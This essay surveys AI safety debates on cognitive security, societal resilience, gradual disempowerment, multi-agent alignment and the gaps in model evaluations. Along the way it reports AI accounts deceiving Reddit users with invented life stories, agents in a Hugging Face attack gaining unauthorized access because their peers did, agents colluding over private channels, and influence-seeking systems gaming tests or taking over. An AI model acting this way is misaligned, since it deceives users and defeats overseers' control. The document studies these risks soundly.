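Some researchers want to protect people's thinking the way others protect computers. Steinhardt defines *cognitive security* as people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions, and argues that AI is already undermining it. In one case, fraudsters on a video call used faked footage to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff of the engineering firm Arup, and an employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transfers. There are also many reports of people, including some with no history of mental illness, developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots.

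In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), Yin and Heng apply the idea to how people form beliefs. They direct a task force on the subject at Stanford University. A leaflet with a false claim may change what the student believes, but she can check the claim. If months of conversation have changed how she weighs evidence, she will check the claim with the same altered judgement and may not notice anything wrong.

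One of their examples is an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, using invented life stories matched to what the AI had inferred about individual users. They scored far higher than nearly all human commenters in the forum's points system for persuasion, and users didn't detect that they were AI. The experiment is evidence that AI can change people's beliefs without their knowing that an AI persuaded them, but not that it made anyone's reasoning worse, which is harder to show.

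The task force plans evaluation tools, a school curriculum, and an inventory of features in AI products that people could abuse, similar to the public lists of known software flaws. Steinhardt wants tests with simulated users, checked against long-term studies of real people. Much of the work on cognitive security would therefore consist of evaluating models by their effects on people.

The word "security" suggests an attacker. Yin and Heng considered alternatives such as "cognitive liberty" but chose "security" partly because people can build these technologies with malicious intent. The term suits fraud and propaganda, but the student has no attacker, so defences designed to detect hostile influence might miss her case.

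### What two resilience programmes do

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, set out its resilience programme in 2026. Zaremba writes there that the early OpenAI team believed AI's benefit to society depended primarily on solving technical alignment. The Foundation still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle". Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions until insulated wires, circuit breakers, electrical codes and independent testing made it safe. The comparison supports both sides of the debate, because insulated wires improve the product itself and electrical codes govern how people install it.

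The programme also supports both. It has four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, securing critical computer systems, AI's impact on young people, and model safety. A grant for independent alignment evaluations could therefore come out of a resilience budget. The Foundation will begin its work on young people, the area closest to the student's case, by paying for research, because families and schools lack good evidence to guide them.

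The AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team focuses on AI in use. Its four priorities are overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as managing an energy grid; emotional dependence, especially among young and vulnerable people; fraud and crime; and instability in the financial system. The team maps who uses AI and for what, studies which people and systems are most vulnerable, develops ways to monitor the risks, and tests possible solutions.

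The team chooses serious harms from current and near-term systems that it believes it can "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against", so measurability shapes this programme too. Fraud meets the criterion fairly easily, because victims report losses and banks keep records of payments. A slow decline in judgement across a whole population would be much harder to track, even though such harms lead some people to favour resilience. Emotional dependence is on the list, so the team has not simply chosen what is easiest to count. But a funder who turned to resilience to avoid the preference for measurable problems would still find that preference here.

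### A vague word

Critics complain that "resilience" can mean almost anything. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) uses it to mean firms' ability to keep important services running when they depend on AI. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) uses it to mean a software company's ability to respond to pressure from AI on its business. A funder who offered grants for "AI resilience" might receive proposals for both kinds of work, neither of which would help the student.

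One reply is to specify the threat and then choose indicators. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) assesses how vulnerable a country is to a given risk, how well it could cope just after a shock, and how it is adapting over the longer term. For cyberattacks, the indicators might include the country's reliance on digital services, how quickly organisations install security updates, and how many specialists it is training. A trial on Australia identified possible improvements, such as larger stockpiles for health emergencies. But Gandhi and colleagues found it difficult to say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no defined ideal or scores from other countries to compare it with. Their prototype also covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks.

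*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) draws distinctions that fit the student better. Psychological resilience would keep her working towards her goals under stress, social resilience would give her friends who could correct her, and organisational resilience would let her university learn from cases like hers. These distinctions make it clearer what to look for, though someone would still have to work out how to measure each kind of resilience.

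### Who has to adapt

Suppose the grandmother loses £3,000 because she has never heard of voice cloning. A campaign that told people like her to be more careful would treat her lack of knowledge as the problem, and the company that sold the software would pay nothing. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the general objection that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people it affects, who then come under pressure to adjust. They warn that the term could become an "empty buzzword", and note that technology companies have used it when opposing regulation.

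Some arguments for resilience invite this suspicion. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". They reason that restrictions burden firms not directly responsible for what criminals do with their products. This reasoning is more persuasive for fraud than for a chatbot designed to keep people talking, where no criminal is involved. Bengio and colleagues also point out that developers bear only some of the potential harm from their systems, which gives them limited incentives to pay for resilience.

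But resilience measures can also put the costs on companies. A law could require the bank or the software company to refund the grandmother. This would be a remedy in the scheme above, and it would give the company a reason to prevent the next fraud. Simons and colleagues propose 16 indicators of what a company that deploys AI agents adds to or takes away from society's resilience, including whether customers can quickly stop an agent, whether the company discloses incidents, and whether it markets agents as "digital workers". They tried the indicators on Microsoft's public documents. But a company could improve its assessment by publishing better documents without changing its products.

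People can also be resilient by refusing to use AI. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI planning tool at a small business centre, includes a community's capacity to refuse AI in its definition of resilience. For the student, refusal is realistic only if she can pass her courses without a chatbot and see a counsellor when she needs one. If her university has cut its counselling service because students now have chatbots, advice to use hers less will not help much. The objection about burdens is therefore a good reason to reject some resilience policies, particularly those that consist only of warnings, but not resilience itself.

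### Too slow or too weak

Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage might be permanent. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Zaremba considers speed the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. Toner doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

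She replies that preparing is still better than relying on restrictions, which will fail sooner or later and leave people unprepared. A developer can also give society more time by releasing a model to a few users first. Some measures are quick. A family can agree on a password in an evening, and regulators can act without waiting for new laws. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes how the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury called on firms in May 2026 to improve their ability to recover from AI-assisted cyberattacks, without introducing any new rules. The objection is strongest where defences depend on slower work, such as replacing the old computer systems of a country's hospitals, which would take years.

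A family password would be useless against an AI system that had taken control of the phone network and the bank. Toner says her argument doesn't cover takeover by AI, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in reply that they expect organisations to withhold important decisions from a system until it has proved reliable on less important ones, and financial controls and safety regulations to limit what a misaligned system could do. They also argue that some centralised safety measures would give AI more power, for instance by letting it see more private data to judge whether a request is malicious.

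The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against relying too much on this reply. The agents gained unauthorized access, and the controls at two technology companies failed to keep them out. Resilience measures might slow a system's attempt to take control or make it easier to notice, but they would offer no protection if the system became able to overpower its defenders.

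## The case that institutions matter more than either

Suppose the student's chatbot stops flattering her, and she learns to check its answers and goes back to seeing her friends. Both research programmes have then succeeded in her case. After graduating, she finds that honest, reliable models do most of the work that firms used to give to graduates, and she lives on a payment from the state. Ministers could cut it without losing tax revenue or labour, since she has no earnings and nobody needs her work. She is in this position even though no model has deceived her and she has done nothing foolish.

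People who think institutions matter more than either programme believe that AI's effects on people depend mainly on what firms, governments and markets have reason to do with it. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper describes safety as work that institutions will always have to do, not a technical problem that researchers can solve once.

### Why institutions serve people at all

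Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument most fully. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well at present.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people to do the work, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to take part.
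3. As AI takes over the work, that need shrinks.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.
5. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
6. If the losses continue together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

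*Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. It can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone.

Most people get their share of what society produces through wages. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 goes to wages. AI triples the total to 300, wages fall to 30, and the state pays people another 60. They now have 90, which makes them 50% richer, but their share has dropped from 60% to 30%, and two thirds of their income depends on a decision that somebody else can reverse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a harsher case, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to survive. It places much of the risk management downstream of the model, in how society integrates AI and whether people's needs are still met.

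The argument about culture is less familiar. An online movement that persuaded its members never to work would once have run short of food and recruits. If AI grows the food and writes the videos, the movement can carry on indefinitely. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises much of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper but calls it a great point that, until now, cultures could only evolve in ways that kept people productive, and therefore alive.

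For the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, whose governments live off a resource such as oil. Such a government needs little tax from its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies could be in the same position, and if AI also did the work of soldiers and officials, the government would no longer depend on those people's willingness to obey. The precedent is suggestive, but oil states differ from other states in many other ways. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so good institutions can survive a change in how the government is funded, at least if they were in place before it.

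The losses reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can pay for media that praise automation. Voters who hear this praise object less when the government relaxes rules on automation, and the company then replaces more staff.

Society might also be unable to reverse its reliance on AI. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change. Having nobody else to do the work would be a problem even if every system were obedient. But the systems would only stop people if they had aims of their own, so that part of his argument is about misalignment.

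### Getting what society can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described a slow catastrophe of this kind. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try a thousand messages to see which ones make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he ought to, because no quick result would show that it had succeeded. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people can achieve these two kinds of goals.

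In his example, a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime, at first by catching more burglars. Later the system finds that reports also fall when they are harder to file. People notice and correct the measure. But as society grows more complicated, correcting the measures becomes too hard for people, so they hand that job to AI systems trained on some other measurable goal. People get richer for a while. Experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is. Meanwhile, any country that slows down falls behind the others.

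The essay's other half concerns AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because that is a good way to get influence. Testing it for good behaviour could make matters worse, since the test would reward whatever only seemed good. The system might behave well until a war or a large cyberattack left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once.

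Supporters of the institutional view often cite *What failure looks like*, but it supports them less than it seems to. Christiano says he is describing what happens if researchers fail at *intent alignment*, getting AI to try to do what people want. In the comments, he adds that in his median outcome they do well enough to avoid catastrophe. Someone could agree with the whole essay and still reasonably fund alignment research next. The essay is a bigger problem for supporters of *measurable* alignment, because a sycophancy score is also an easily measured goal.

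### Who receives a technique

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and how. When researchers find a better way to make a model do what people want, AI companies use it almost at once to ship products and to build tools for their own developers. Safety work therefore almost always brings more powerful AI sooner. Critch wants technical researchers to develop an explicit social model of how companies, governments and individuals will use their results.

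David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes the related point in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that partial success at alignment could be more dangerous than failure. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it is then enormous. Krueger also doesn't think that choosing whom AI obeys solves the problem. If AI obeys its developers, they gain extreme power, and if it obeys each user, the result may look like anarchy.

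Some commenters on Critch's essay were unconvinced. One would say that an obedient AI that destroyed the world at somebody's request had been successfully aligned, and that things went wrong afterward anyway. By that definition, it is coherent to study alignment on its own. If most of the danger comes from AI with the wrong goals, and little from AI that obeys the wrong people, then work on obedience helps on average, whoever ends up using it.

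This is a fair reply to the claim that alignment research makes no sense in isolation. But a claim about what happens "on average" depends on a guess about who will use the result. A researcher who makes that guess has a social model, if a crude one, so Critch's advice to think it through still applies.

### Whether alignment composes

A property *composes* if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. A wall of red bricks is red. Quietness doesn't compose, because 200 people who each speak quietly can make a noisy room. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment doesn't compose either, since a group of aligned systems may be misaligned, and that even an aligned group may do harm once it deals with people and institutions.

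He cites four studies of groups of AI agents. De Marzo and colleagues examined how opinions spread among agents, counting an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position. The agents' tendency to conform could push a whole population to the opposite position. As a simplified example, suppose each of 100 agents, on its own, gives the answer its developer wants 70% of the time, but copies the first two agents whenever those two agree. In 9% of groups (0.3 × 0.3), the first two both give the unwanted answer and all the others repeat it. If the 100 agents answered independently, a majority would almost never give the unwanted answer.

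Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of several agents, using models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals, but their solutions did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel. Some agents began to pursue conflicting goals, and the group's performance fell, although agents that discussed colluding did not always collude. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially change the group's decision.

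Großmann acknowledges that these studies use different notions of alignment, and that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. This caveat is important because if each agent had a small fault that the group made larger, better alignment of individual agents might also fix the group. De Marzo's definition is also weak, because changing one's mind after listening to others is not misalignment in any ordinary sense. Shen's comparison is the most useful of the four, since it measures something a company would care about and holds the models' training roughly constant.

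The Hugging Face attack raises the same difficulty. Großmann quotes one of the agents, which had recognised that the attack was out of bounds: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent was plainly influenced by the others. But an agent that will join an attack because its peers have is hard to describe as aligned in the first place.

Cases where the systems never interact provide better support. Großmann notes that many institutions rely on the fact that using them takes effort. Suppose 100 students a year appeal against a mark at a university, and a committee spends three hours on each appeal, or 300 hours in total. Once a chatbot can draft an honest appeal in ten minutes, 2,000 students appeal, and the committee needs 6,000 hours. It can reject most appeals unread or buy an AI system to read them. Every chatbot did what its user legitimately wanted, so the argument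 doesn't depend on a hidden fault in any of them.

Großmann argues that expecting a properly aligned chatbot to consider the committee too moves the problem to the level of groups. If researchers need a separate standard for groups, the guarantee for single systems does not extend to groups, and the same problem recurs when groups deal with institutions. The standard can also change. Years of contact with AI may make people more willing to let it act for them, so that they come to approve of behaviour they would once have called misaligned.

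His title claims more than this argument can support. The "neither solvable" half relies partly on theorems about the limits of verification, which concern worst cases, and he accepts that researchers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. He also wants money spent now on making both institutions and societies more resilient, so his practical conclusion is not purely institutional.

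### Would aligned advisers warn people?

If AI systems were honest and wise, people could ask them whether humans were losing control and what to do about it. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman expects people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it straight away to make AI more aligned, and to reverse most manipulation caused by maximising clicks. He thinks a society halfway to losing control would be unstable, and would either recover or lose nearly everything.

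Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned AI might be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and the AI could be better in all these respects. Handing over decisions might even increase people's effective control. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, has not lost control of her life. But she can get a second opinion or change surgeons, and handing decisions to AI is much safer while people can still take them back.

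Good advice would help most where people don't know about the danger, and less where they see it but still have a reason to go on. Suppose two competing firms must each decide whether to replace their human managers with AI. If both do, many of their customers lose their incomes and buy less. The table shows one firm's profit, using invented figures.

| | The other firm keeps its managers | The other firm replaces them |
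|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its managers** | 10 | 4 |
| **This firm replaces them** | 12 | 7 |

An honest adviser would warn the directors that if both firms replace their managers, each will earn 7 instead of 10. It would also have to tell them that replacing is better for their own firm whatever the other does. The directors of both firms could believe the warning and still replace their managers.

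A fine of 4 for replacing managers would lower the bottom row to 8 and 3, and both firms would then do better to keep them. AI advisers could help design and negotiate such a rule and detect cheating. But a government would normally have to impose it, and a government has less reason to protect managers if it no longer depends on their taxes and votes. Advisers are therefore most useful early, while governments still need people.

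A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that a strong enough form of *corrigibility*, roughly a system's disposition to let people correct it, would solve the whole problem. That depends on who can correct the system. A firm's AI could accept every correction from the firm's directors and still leave the graduate it replaced with no say.

Davidson also suggests that society might be able to deal with gradual problems as they emerge, which may not be possible with a sudden takeover. Society often could, so the institutional argument is strongest for losses that look like prosperity until late in the process, as in Christiano's story.

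### Whether anyone can observe it yet

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real people organise, vote and fight. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

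The history of the British monarchy partly supports Jedlička. The government still acts in the name of a monarch who decides almost nothing, which fits the disempowerment argument's prediction that formal authority can outlast real power. But the monarchy lost much of its power in open conflict, through civil war, an execution and the overthrow of another king, rather than in a gradual decline that nobody noticed. However, opposition does not guarantee a good result, and strikes only work while employers need the strikers. Jedlička has shown that more outcomes are possible than the gradual account allows, but not which of them is likely.

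The mechanism is still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking quantities such as the share of income that goes to human labour, AI's role in the culture people consume, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. These would show whether people's participation was falling, but not whether institutions had become less responsive as a result, and labour's share of income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, which would help most in testing whether lower participation makes institutions less responsive. One could compare public bodies that have automated much of their work with similar ones that haven't, and see which still change course when residents complain. Researchers can look for situational disempowerment in chat logs, but this would detect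 distorted judgement in conversations rather than lost influence over a government.

### What a researcher could do

Some of this work could start now. A team could repeat Shen's comparison with groups of 2, 10 and 50 agents, then add an agent whose only job is to object, and see whether the ethical scores recover. Großmann cites proposals for simulations in which cooperation and competition strain alignment, and for tests of whether rules, monitoring and penalties stop agents from overusing shared computing power. These studies would have scenarios, graders and scores, much like existing alignment evaluations.

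Work on human institutions is slower and less well defined. Großmann wants developers and public bodies to prepare joint responses, for instance to a flood of AI-written submissions, and wants whoever deploys an agent to remain identifiable and accountable. Critch admits to offering no general method. Legislatures would have to make the most consequential changes, such as to who owns AI companies and how they are taxed. A $10 million grant could pay for good proposals, but it couldn't get them passed. The position's main weakness as advice to a funder is that institutions can be important without research being able to change them much.

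### What the other positions would have to concede

If the institutional view is right, people who put measurable alignment first would have to stop treating a good score for one model as evidence about a group of agents or the society that uses them. They would need tests at those levels too. They would also have to accept that success has a drawback, since firms will replace people sooner with a model they can trust. Their argument from irreversible harm would be even weaker. They could still hold that a takeover is no less likely, and that deceptive models would make every institutional problem harder.

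Those who put human resilience first would have to concede that good judgement doesn't give people bargaining power. The student can be immune to flattery and fraud and still have nothing that an employer or a minister needs. The resilience scheme of avoiding, defending against and remedying harms relies on banks, regulators and courts having some reason to help her. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will withhold important decisions from unproven AI would also look weaker, since a firm that waits may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

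How much this argument weakens the case for resilience depends on what its advocates mean by the word. Narayanan and Kapoor already include protecting the free press and building expertise in government, and someone with that broad a view could accept most of the institutional argument and still call their approach resilience. Someone who means only school workshops and warnings about chatbots could not, because these would leave every firm and government with the same incentives as before.

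## What evaluations of models leave out

The student's chatbot passed all its developer's safety tests, but by May she had mostly stopped asking her friends for advice. Critics of alignment evaluation find this unsurprising, because most tests examine a model's replies and not the people who read them. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in detail in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*. They start with a similar case, a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. One of them works at OpenAI, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

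A 2023 review by Weidinger and colleagues and a 2024 review by Röttger and colleagues found that most safety evaluations scored single replies to prompts that researchers had written. Some tests did involve human participants or several turns, but the testers usually assumed a malicious user trying to make the model misbehave, which the student isn't doing.

Ibrahim and colleagues criticize current tests for being static, treating all users as alike, and having weak *construct validity* for interaction harms. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures.

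### Short tests and long use

A static test scores fixed inputs and outputs in isolation. If a manager uses a chatbot to summarise job applications, one slightly biased summary might make no difference, but the same slight bias in every summary for a year could change how the manager judges applicants. Testing any single summary would show little wrong. Some behaviour also appears only after a few turns of conversation. For example, models sometimes express human-like desires that were absent from their first reply.

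Developers have corrected part of this fault. Bloom and Petri test models over whole conversations. In 2025, OpenAI said it needed to improve its safeguards in long conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) then estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm. But one long conversation differs from hundreds of short ones spread over a year. Unlike a simulated user, the student sees her flatmate, misses lectures and changes her mind between conversations.

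### One imaginary user

Researchers or paid online workers write most test prompts, and graders score the replies without considering who the user is. Real users differ, and models adapt to them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models refuse dangerous requests at different rates depending on who the user seems to be, and that they give more toxic replies to African American English than to Standard American English. Testers who wrote only in Standard American English would miss this difference in toxicity.

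The same reply can be safe for one person and risky for another. Suppose a student asks about a quarrel with her flatmate, and the chatbot suggests taking a few days to herself. This is reasonable advice if she has plenty of friends, but bad advice if she has hardly spoken to anyone in a month. A grader who sees only the question and the reply can't tell which is the case.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure this difference. They put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking account of debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge scored each reply twice on a scale of 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given. For highly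 vulnerable clients, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with low vulnerability, it stayed about the same or rose slightly.

A chatbot might give a vulnerable user better advice if she told it about her circumstances. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that users said they would mention and the facts that professionals thought most important, because the two lists largely coincided. By May, though, the student has told her chatbot far more than five facts, and the study did not cover chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

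The direction of these results is more credible than their size. No experts checked the AI judge's scores, and the judge may score almost any advice lower when it is given details of someone's debts and illness. The scores are also only predictions of harm, because nobody acted on the advice.

### Replies and their effects

A tester can tell whether a reply contains illegal material just by reading it. The harm in manipulation, however, lies in what the reply does to someone, and a tester can correctly identify manipulative language without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want evidence that links particular patterns in a model's replies to changes in people's beliefs, decisions, moods or dependence.

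In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap by sorting AI's effects into three orders. *First-order effects* are a system's immediate outputs. *Second-order effects* are the longer-term consequences that may follow when people use it, and *third-order effects* are broader changes that come from AI's role in society. In the student's case, an honest reply is a first-order effect, and seeing her friends less would be a second-order effect. If universities closed their counselling services because students had chatbots, that would be a third-order effect. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can measure only first-order effects.

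OpenAI's test for emotional reliance is an example of this problem. The company worries about users who become attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their real relationships, which describes the student fairly well. In the test, another model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break company policy on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.507 for the August 2025 version of the default model and 0.976 for the October version, where 1 means no violations.

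This is a large improvement in how the model replies to difficult messages, but we can't tell from it whether any user became less dependent. The chatbot could encourage the student to call a friend, and she could still keep talking to it until midnight.

### Bringing the user into the test

Ibrahim and colleagues propose *interactive evaluations*, which follow how a model and a user affect each other over many turns and, ideally, many occasions. Researchers first choose a scenario by asking what the user wants, how she uses the model (to delegate a task, for example, or just to chat), and who might be harmed. That could be the target of a malicious user, the user herself, or somebody she harms without meaning to. The student's scenario would be open-ended conversation that harms the user.

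The researchers then write down how they think the harm comes about. For the student, the chain might be:

*training rewards agreement → the chatbot agrees with her → she trusts its judgement more → she asks her friends less*

Researchers could vary or measure each link in the chain. One group of volunteers could use a chatbot that agrees less often, and another the ordinary version. Researchers could compare how much each group regretted its decisions, as measured by an established questionnaire, and how often people followed the chatbot's advice. If people trusted the more agreeable chatbot more but saw their friends as often as before, the last link would be wrong.

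Evaluations can involve people in several ways, each with a serious drawback. Logs of real conversations are realistic and numerous enough to contain rare events, but companies own most of them, they raise privacy problems, and they seldom show what caused what. Controlled studies identify causes better but are expensive and artificial. Simulated users are cheap, and researchers can put them in situations that would be unethical for a real teenager, but they tend to oversimplify marginalised groups, and researchers have to check them against real people.

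Schwartz and colleagues favour *field testing*, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks while researchers record the conversations and what people do afterwards. They acknowledge that most people regard such work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarking. They also warn that results from thousands of users do not automatically support conclusions about jobs or democracy. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise acknowledge that controlled studies may measure effects on individuals well but miss changes in institutions. The chatbot that took over the graduate's work could therefore pass an excellent interactive evaluation, since it never harmed anyone who talked to it.

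### What 16 benchmarks measure

Interactive tests exist, so how much current benchmarks leave out is an empirical question. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues published an audit of 11 benchmarks, including a test of AI judges that served as a control. They then added five more benchmarks. Two trained coders from outside the research team used the documentation to score each benchmark on eight features. A benchmark scored 2 if it explicitly measured the feature, 1 if it did so partly or incidentally, and 0 if it did not.

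| What the benchmark might measure | Explicitly | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model clarifies unclear requests | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Whether users can steer how it reaches an answer | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Whether it helps users check the answer | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Whether it keeps track of earlier turns | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Whether it maintains a shared understanding | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Who has to notice and repair mistakes | 1 | 1 | 14 |
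| Whether it adapts to the particular user | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Whether it works under realistic rules and oversight | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The coders gave the same score in 120 of 128 cases, or about 94%. Most of the scores are zeros, so two people would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Vishwarupe and colleagues report a κ of 0.87, which is high for a judgement of this kind, though the coders agreed less about whether benchmarks measure how models handle unclear requests. With an observed agreement of 94%, that κ implies a chance agreement of about 52%, since (0.94 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) is about 0.87.

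None of the coded benchmarks measures whether a model helps users check its answers. Suppose someone who takes lisinopril for blood pressure asks about adding a potassium supplement. The model could help her check its answer by stating its assumptions, such as healthy kidneys, and naming the blood test that would settle the matter. A benchmark can give full marks to a correct answer that does neither. One coder wanted to give partial credit to HELM, a large suite of tests, because it measures explanations. The other argued that these measures serve researchers, not users, and HELM's final score was zero.

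Collecting data from real users doesn't solve the problem by itself. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logged conversations but scores a single reply to each task, which leaves most of the interaction out of the score.

The audit is weaker evidence about the tests that matter most to people who put measurable alignment first. Two of the 16 benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, test knowledge and reasoning, so nobody would expect them to measure support for users. None of the 16 tests whether a model schemes against its developer. The audit therefore shows a gap in popular benchmarks, but not what the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra left out. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that a different list of features would have produced a different audit.

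### One instruction, three models

A gap in benchmarks would matter less if a model behaved similarly wherever companies used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this with 180 transcripts from three models, none of which is now the latest from its developer. They gave each model the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four scaffolds, which in this study were only different standing instructions. Coders who did not know which instruction a model had received scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer. The table gives the average score for the 12 questions that left out important information.

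| Standing instruction | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask about missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With the last instruction, Claude reached the maximum on all 12 questions, while GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama did best as a plain chatbot, although the differences between its scores could be due to chance. If these results hold up, a company can't assume that an instruction that works with one model will work with another, and a plain model's score may be a poor guide to the product built on it.

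A product can be better or worse than the score suggests. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evidence from a lower level, such as single replies, sets only an upper limit on what one may claim about a deployed system. Their own result contradicts this, because Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with the right instruction.

GPT-4o's average of 0.33 in the test is hard to reconcile with an example that Vishwarupe and colleagues give outside it. In that example, GPT-4o responds to the same kind of instruction with a confidence level, a list of assumptions and ways to verify the answer, and they score the reply 2. One possible explanation is that the instruction never took effect in the test. *Auditing the Audit*, a study of how checks on benchmarks go wrong, includes changes that silently do nothing among five faults that can alter or reverse a conclusion. Another team should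 repeat the test before anyone relies on the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o.

Tests of models may still be useful. If GPT-4o really behaves the same way under all four instructions, one test would be enough to predict this behaviour under any of them. But the test did not measure effects on people, because no user tried to check anything. Someone in a hurry, for example, may skip a list of assumptions however good it is.

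### Who decides what to test

Some harms are missing from tests because they are hard to measure, and others because an organisation decided to leave them out. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

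OpenAI also published its criteria for the risks it tracks, which must be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that builds up slowly but can still be reversed fails the last criterion, however many people it affects. The student's case would probably fail both that criterion and "measurable". The criteria are defensible for deciding what could justify stopping a release, but they exclude much of what worries supporters of resilience.

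In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI no longer listed persuasion even as a research category, its label for possible severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria. Fortune (2025) reported similar criticism. It also reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

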